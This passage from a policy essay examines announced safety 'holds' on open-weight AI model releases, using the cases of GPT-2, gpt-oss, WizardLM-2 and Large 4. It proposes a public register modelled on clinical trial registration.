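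The quality of the review is much less visible. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care only because a federal law already required companies to report their emissions. There is no comparable public data on how thoroughly AI developers test models before publishing them. Researchers repeating the study for holds would have to rely mostly on what developers chose to disclose, as Wang and colleagues did.

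### Are holds just publicity?

Critics say companies announce restraint to attract favourable coverage, and they have made this charge in most detail against Anthropic's November delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic listed on the stock market, and the company had released its newest products before the listing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for other work.

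Anthropic drew similar suspicions in June, when it called on AI companies to slow or pause frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public a few days earlier.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't prove that investors rewarded the delay. But there is no sign that investors punished the company for waiting.

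The best evidence against the charge is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, the company said it had recently chosen to delay training a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft, and listed this among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, and Tech Trenches itself believes some delay took place. Many current and former employees would also know if the company had invented it. The four-month wait with Mythos is further evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts real costs, although the estimate of what it lost comes from Amodei.

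A developer can also welcome publicity for a hold and still be sincere about it. Good coverage is part of r in the earlier analysis, so it can make waiting feasible for a developer that already wants to wait. But the coverage comes when the developer announces the hold, before anyone knows whether the review was any good, so a developer that cares only about its image can get most of the benefit from a short wait and a few vague tests.

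The charge is most persuasive against a hold on weights when the developer had another reason to wait. Mistral was still training Large 4, so it might have published on the same date without any security review. A developer in that position can best answer its critics by showing that the review changed something, such as a safeguard or the release date.

### Regulators who could block a release

Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. He argues that the public would still be at risk if most developers followed safety standards and one did not. Mathur reports that under Amodei's proposed law, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. Regulators could block a commercial release if they judged the risks unacceptable, and could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

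Under a power like this, no developer could publish before passing the tests, so a careful one wouldn't lose users to a competitor that skips them. Amodei also wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can contribute to research on its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements, with states free to impose stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

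Some critics think the proposal would protect large companies. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors and have more influence over the standards. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, told his followers that Amodei had given too little thought to who would control the regulators, according to Freedom Bunker. Others want much stricter rules. Congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

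thezvi supports mandatory testing but worries that the tests will have no teeth. The major companies already test their models, so a law would add little unless a bad result had consequences. Setting a blocking threshold in advance would help, for the same reasons that it helps in a voluntary review.

For open weights, the larger difficulty with such a law is that American regulators could prevent an American company from publishing a model but couldn't prevent a Chinese company from publishing a similar one. American developers would then lose users to foreign competitors instead of to one another, and attackers could download the foreign model.

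### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a Hugging Face report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on the site in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The institute thinks American models do worse partly because their releases are voluntary and irregular, so software companies can't plan around them.

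The largest American AI companies are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to copy a stronger one. The institute proposes requiring companies that accept this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

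This would make the review a condition of release while giving companies something in return. If Congress wrote the protection broadly enough, it might also let them agree to wait for one another's reviews. The protection would appeal mainly to closed developers that fear distillation. A company that already publishes its best models has less to gain, and Chinese developers would remain outside the arrangement.

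The plan would also lead to more open-weight releases, so its effect on safety depends heavily on the evaluation. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and it believes the range that satisfies both conditions may be narrow. A fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to pass a model outside that range. Congress could reduce that pressure by letting a company keep its antitrust protection when a failed evaluation delays a release.

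## What would a public record of holds show?

Most arguments about holds rely on a few cases that people remember incompletely. A public record would describe every hold in the same form, so that readers could compare them and see which facts are missing. OpenAI wanted to start building up such cases in 2019, when it first held back a language model. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle risky research, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said researchers would have to create these examples if none existed.

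### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as Large 4, and could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Clark and Dario Amodei helped write, said the company would not release the trained model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI published a much smaller version and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

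This was not yet a hold, because OpenAI hadn't said it intended to publish the full model. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before the next. In August it said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of a smaller version could change this plan. OpenAI published the full model's weights on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported.

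Between stages, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others would replicate the model and whether anyone was misusing it. It also gave the full model to four research organisations. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning.

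Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In Cornell's survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size and 6.07 for the next smaller one.

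OpenAI wrote that the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to publish. But OpenAI had already published the half-size model in August, so this comparison measured only what the last stage added. Dividing a release into stages tends to make each stage look harmless. The increase over the May version was more than four times as large.

Earlier research from Cornell had made OpenAI more cautious. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI never named a score that would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell how much either finding affected its decision. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

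### Was the wait for GPT-2 worthwhile?

Many academics thought from the start that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 was unjustified. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it back to attract media attention.

Hugh Zhang gave a more detailed objection in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, but that people can protect themselves from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, once they know what these can do. He thought Photoshop had done limited damage, despite being easy to use, because everyone has heard of it. Zhang accepted that a short delay might give the public time to adjust, and asked OpenAI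 to commit to a release date.

His argument is fairly convincing for a model whose main danger was fake news. It doesn't apply to a model that can break into computers, because knowing about an attack doesn't patch the software. A fixed date would also have left OpenAI little room to respond to what its partners found.

Replication was a bigger problem for the hold. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two critics of the hold, then at Brown University, went further and published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe the release as a way to let others build on the model. Vanya Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output.

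OpenAI waited another two months anyway. In November it explained that larger models had come out since August, but that it had kept to its plan so that the community would have a complete example of a staged release. The hold had some influence. The Allen Institute for AI explicitly adopted a similar approach for its model Grover, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

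### OpenAI's two delays in 2025

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model for almost six years. Altman announced one on 31 March 2025, then delayed it twice for different reasons. In June he said the team had made an unexpected research advance and needed more time, according to ActuIA. On 11 July he cited additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after he announced the second delay.

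Only the second delay counts as a hold, because OpenAI's explanation for the June delay had nothing to do with security. A record should still mention the first, since a project already delayed for one reason may well have several reasons for a second delay. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's July announcement, and some developers online speculated that OpenAI feared the comparison. One developer claimed to have heard that OpenAI had discovered a big problem just before launch. Gizmodo found no confirmation from OpenAI that Kimi K2 had caused the delay.

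### WizardLM-2, published before its test

In April 2024 the WizardLM team, part of Microsoft Research Asia, announced three open-weight models and called the largest the best open model in its internal evaluation. Microsoft deleted the weights from Hugging Face and GitHub within hours. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the team's apology of 16 April, which said the team had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check on how readily a model produces text such as insults, threats and sexual material.

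Microsoft already had a rule that should have produced a hold. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* cites a report by The Information that the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The Beijing team said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process.

The withdrawal came too late to contain the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from hosting sites can be a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but the barrier was low here because the copies were easy to find. The withdrawal also made the model more popular. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers,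 described Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic.

OctoAI then had the testing firm Vijil put 9,900 prompts to the largest model. It reported a score of 98.33 (higher is better), against 89.46 for the Mistral model Microsoft started from and 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, another Mistral model. The 92.93 looks wrong, because it is lower than all nine category scores OctoAI lists for that model. Averaging those scores by number of prompts gives 98.6, almost the same as WizardLM-2's 98.9. The starting model averages 90.4 on the same basis, so WizardLM-2 still improves on it.

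The skipped test would therefore probably have found little, at least if it resembled Vijil's. But OctoAI had an interest in that result because it was offering the model to its own customers, and toxicity tests don't cover hacking or weapons.

### Other possible holds in 2026

Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small probably qualifies as an announced hold. The most likely Chinese candidate is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but it is unclear whether Z.ai announced beforehand that the weights were waiting for its safety evaluations. A developer that describes a careful review after publishing the weights may not have announced a hold.

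It is also unclear whether Meta announced a hold before releasing Muse Spark Open, one of the open models in Mistral's October comparison charts. The same is true of Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A record should list such cases separately until someone finds a dated announcement, because counting every late release as a hold would make holds look more common than they are.

### What an entry should contain

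An entry would need ten items:

1. **Model and files.** The exact version, with a fingerprint of each file. A name is not enough, since OpenAI gave the size of its second GPT-2 model as 345 million parameters in May 2019 and 355 million in August.
2. **Dates.** When the developer announced the hold, when it expected to decide, and when it published the weights or cancelled the release. The entry should use one time zone, because Altman's announcement on the evening of 11 July in California came on 12 July in Europe.
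3. **Stated reason.** The developer's own words, including any commercial or technical reasons and any earlier delays.
4. **Reviewers.** Everyone the developer engaged, including those who never report.
5. **Threshold.** The result that would stop or delay publication, and the date on which the developer fixed it.
6. **Findings.** The score on each test as well as the overall conclusion. OctoAI's odd average is visible only because it also printed the category scores.
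7. **Changes.** What the developer changed in the model or its safeguards, and which finding led to each change.
8. **Access during the hold.** Who could use the model, in what form and with which restrictions.
9. **Comparable models.** Similar open-weight models that other developers released in the meantime.
10. **Confirmation.** For each of the other items, whether the evidence comes from the developer, a reviewer or something anyone can check.

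The entry should also distinguish "none" from "unknown", because the public learns something useful when a developer says it set no threshold, but not when it never mentions thresholds.

The table fills in these items for GPT-2, gpt-oss and Large 4, with WizardLM-2 as a comparison case that had no hold.

| | GPT-2 (full model) | gpt-oss | WizardLM-2 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint before release | None known | None known | None known | None known |
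| Hold announced | 14 February 2019; plan to stage the release in May | 11 July 2025 | No hold | 6 October 2026 |
| Expected end | None at first | None given | Not applicable | End of October |
| Weights published | 5 November 2019 | 5 August 2025 | 15 or 16 April 2024; withdrawn within hours | 29 October 2026 |
| Stated reason | Deceptive, biased or abusive text | Safety tests and high-risk areas | Missed toxicity test (reason for withdrawal) | Security testing |
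| Reviewers | OpenAI and four research organisations | OpenAI, SecureBio, METR and Daniel Kang | Vijil, after the withdrawal; Microsoft's own test unknown | Security firms, vetted partners and unnamed state authorities |
| Threshold | None announced | "High" capability in OpenAI's framework | Approval by Microsoft's board; criteria unknown | None announced |
| Findings | Text is convincing; no strong evidence of misuse | Below High | Low toxicity, according to Vijil | Benchmark scores and endorsements; findings on risk unknown |
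| Changes to the model | None reported | Unknown | Unknown | More training; any link to the review is unclear |
| Access meanwhile | Public had smaller versions; partners had the full model | No public access | Anyone could find copies | Paid API; partners had a less restricted version |
| Comparable open models released meanwhile | OpenGPT-2 | Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Not applicable | Probably an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
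| Confirmed by outsiders | Replication; some partners' results | Some biology tests; parts of the method | Spread of copies; toxicity scores | Preview's benchmark scores |

Some of these cells are less certain than they look. OctoAI wrote that Microsoft announced WizardLM-2 on a Monday, while The Information reported that it was published on the Tuesday. The entry for DeepSeek relies on the label "1017" in Mistral's charts, which probably means a version from 17 October. If so, DeepSeek released an open model 11 days into the hold that scored higher than Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index.

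The gpt-oss column is the fullest because OpenAI published a paper about its tests. But the most important cell, whether the review changed the weights, is blank because nobody outside OpenAI can tell. It is also unclear how much of the testing OpenAI did before it announced the delay on 11 July and how much it did afterward.

### Lengths and changes

The three holds lasted 264, 25 and 23 days. The median of 25 days is a better summary than the average of 104, which isn't close to any of them. GPT-2's 264 days also depends on when the hold is said to have started. It lasted about six months if it began in May with the plan to stage the release, and about two and a half months if it began in August, when OpenAI first said it planned to publish the full model.

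With more entries, researchers could compare each hold's expected end date with its actual one. A developer that always releases weights on the planned day may be good at planning, or it may never let a review's findings delay a release. Holds that overran for a stated reason would be some of the best evidence that reviews affect when weights are released.

The table contains no documented case in which a reviewer's finding led the developer to change the weights. OpenAI reported no such change to GPT-2, but the answer is unknown for gpt-oss and unclear for Large 4, so the true number could be zero, one or two. An "unknown" is a more serious gap in this row than in almost any other, because fixing problems is one of the main reasons to hold weights back.

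### How often does a review stop a release?

None of the three holds ended with the developer refusing to publish. To see how little this proves, suppose every hold has the same chance q of ending in refusal. The chance that n holds all end in publication is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Holds with no refusal (n) | 95% upper bound on the refusal rate |
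|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three holds are therefore consistent with a refusal rate of zero or of more than half. Adding Inkling-Small would lower the upper bound only to 53%. If developers announced three holds a year, they would need about 20 years to reach the 59 required to lower it to 5%.

A single refusal wouldn't establish the true refusal rate either. If one of ten holds ended in refusal, the usual 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%. The details of the case would be far more informative than the rate, since they would show what result a developer considered bad enough to give up a release.

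The formula also assumes that the holds are comparable, and these are not. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about fake news, whereas Mistral's partners tested a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. A developer with dangerous models and strict thresholds should refuse release more often than one whose model lags behind several already available, so an average of their refusal rates may not apply to either.

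Another problem is that the holds may not be independent, since OpenAI was responsible for two of the three. If a company decides once that it will always publish on schedule, we learn little more from ten of its holds than from one, and the bound should be closer to 95% than to 26%. Developers also copy one another's methods and hire the same few evaluators, so a weakness in one review may recur in others.

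Even a well-measured refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the models were safe, that the reviews were weak, or that developers announced holds only for models they expected to pass. Readers would need the reviews' thresholds and findings to tell these explanations apart.

Some holds may never formally end, because a developer can stop mentioning a model without cancelling its release. Leaving these holds out of the record would hide the cases most likely to be refusals to release the weights. The record could report them separately, marking a hold as lapsed if the developer has neither published the weights nor explained the delay within, say, six months of the expected end.

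### What a record would miss

The most serious gap in the record is unannounced holds. A developer can test a model in private and shelve it if the result is bad. Suppose developers privately review 100 models they had hoped to publish, shelve 20 as too dangerous, and announce holds for 40 of the remaining 80. The record would contain 40 holds and no refusals. The formula would give an upper bound of 7%, although the true refusal rate was 20%. More entries of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

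The record would also need to include models released without a hold. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell how common holds are or whether held models cause less harm. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because developers have more reason to hold models they consider dangerous. Held models might do more damage after release than the others, even if every review had helped.

Developers may describe commercial delays as security reviews because that sounds more responsible. Recording the developer's exact words, the model's training dates and any earlier delays would help readers tell the two apart.

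Finally, a public record can't show how much harm holds prevent, because nobody can observe harm that didn't happen. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, which could mean that the staged release worked or that the danger was small. Brown University's copy offers a partial test, since its weights were public for more than two months while OpenAI still withheld its own. If the copy was about as good as the original, the lack of visible misuse in that time suggests that the last part of OpenAI's hold prevented little. This doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published the weights in February, before the replications and the research on detection.

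A public record could also lead some developers to stop announcing holds, to avoid an unflattering entry. Whoever keeps the record should therefore include releases with no announced hold, so that readers can see when a developer announced nothing.

### What clinical trials do differently

Medicine had a similar problem with results that companies chose not to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 trials with what medical journals published about them. The agency judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because companies had left most of the unfavourable trials unpublished and presented others in a better light.

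Trial registration addresses this by recording the plan before anyone knows the result. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling the first patient. Each entry names the main outcome the trial will measure, so readers can tell if the researchers later report a different one or never report.

There is some evidence that registration matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials. Other things changed over those years, so registration may explain only part of the difference.

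On the day it announces a hold, a developer could likewise register the model version, the reviewers, the threshold and the date it expects to decide. If it can't reveal the threshold yet, it can register a hash commitment instead. A developer that later published a model above its own threshold would have to explain why.

The plan also has to allow for changes, because comparable models may come out during a review, as they did with gpt-oss. Trial registries keep every earlier version of an entry, so readers can see what the researchers changed and when. A register of holds could do the same.

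Registering a plan doesn't ensure that it is followed, though. In a project called COMPare, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. Medical journals can at least refuse to publish an unregistered trial, whereas a developer can release open weights without anyone's permission. The nearest equivalent to a journal is a hosting site such as Hugging Face, which could display a hold's entry next to the download or mark models that have none. Large customers could also ask to see an entry before they adopt a model.

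### What existing AI registers record

Several public databases already contain some of the information an entry would include. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers similar cases from the news. These databases could help researchers look for misuse of a model after its release, but they wouldn't record a hold that ended in a safe release, because they only cover cases where something has gone wrong.

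The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, had 100 indicators, including whether a developer disclosed how it decides to release a model and how it carried out the release. Readers can learn from such an index that a company has published a procedure, but not whether the company followed it for a particular model. Voluntary disclosure is also fragile, as the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

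Hugging Face's records are closer to what a register of holds needs. The site displays a SHA-256 fingerprint for each large file in a model's repository and keeps a dated history of changes. These records would supply the release date and the identity of the files for most open-weight models. But the history starts when the developer uploads the files, after the hold is over. It also disappears if the developer deletes the repository, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, so an independent register would need to keep its own copy.

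The public reports that California's SB 53 requires could supply some of the findings for large developers. The EU's AI Office receives fuller reports from signatories of the Code. Like the Food and Drug Administration before clinical trials were publicly registered, it has access to unfavourable results that outsiders never see. The Office could publish the dates of each report and the names of the evaluators without releasing sensitive test results.

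These sources still leave out the start of the hold, the threshold and the reason for the final decision. Only the developer and its reviewers have that information at the time, and it is much harder to reconstruct later. Recording it would take a page or two per model, which is little work compared with the testing.
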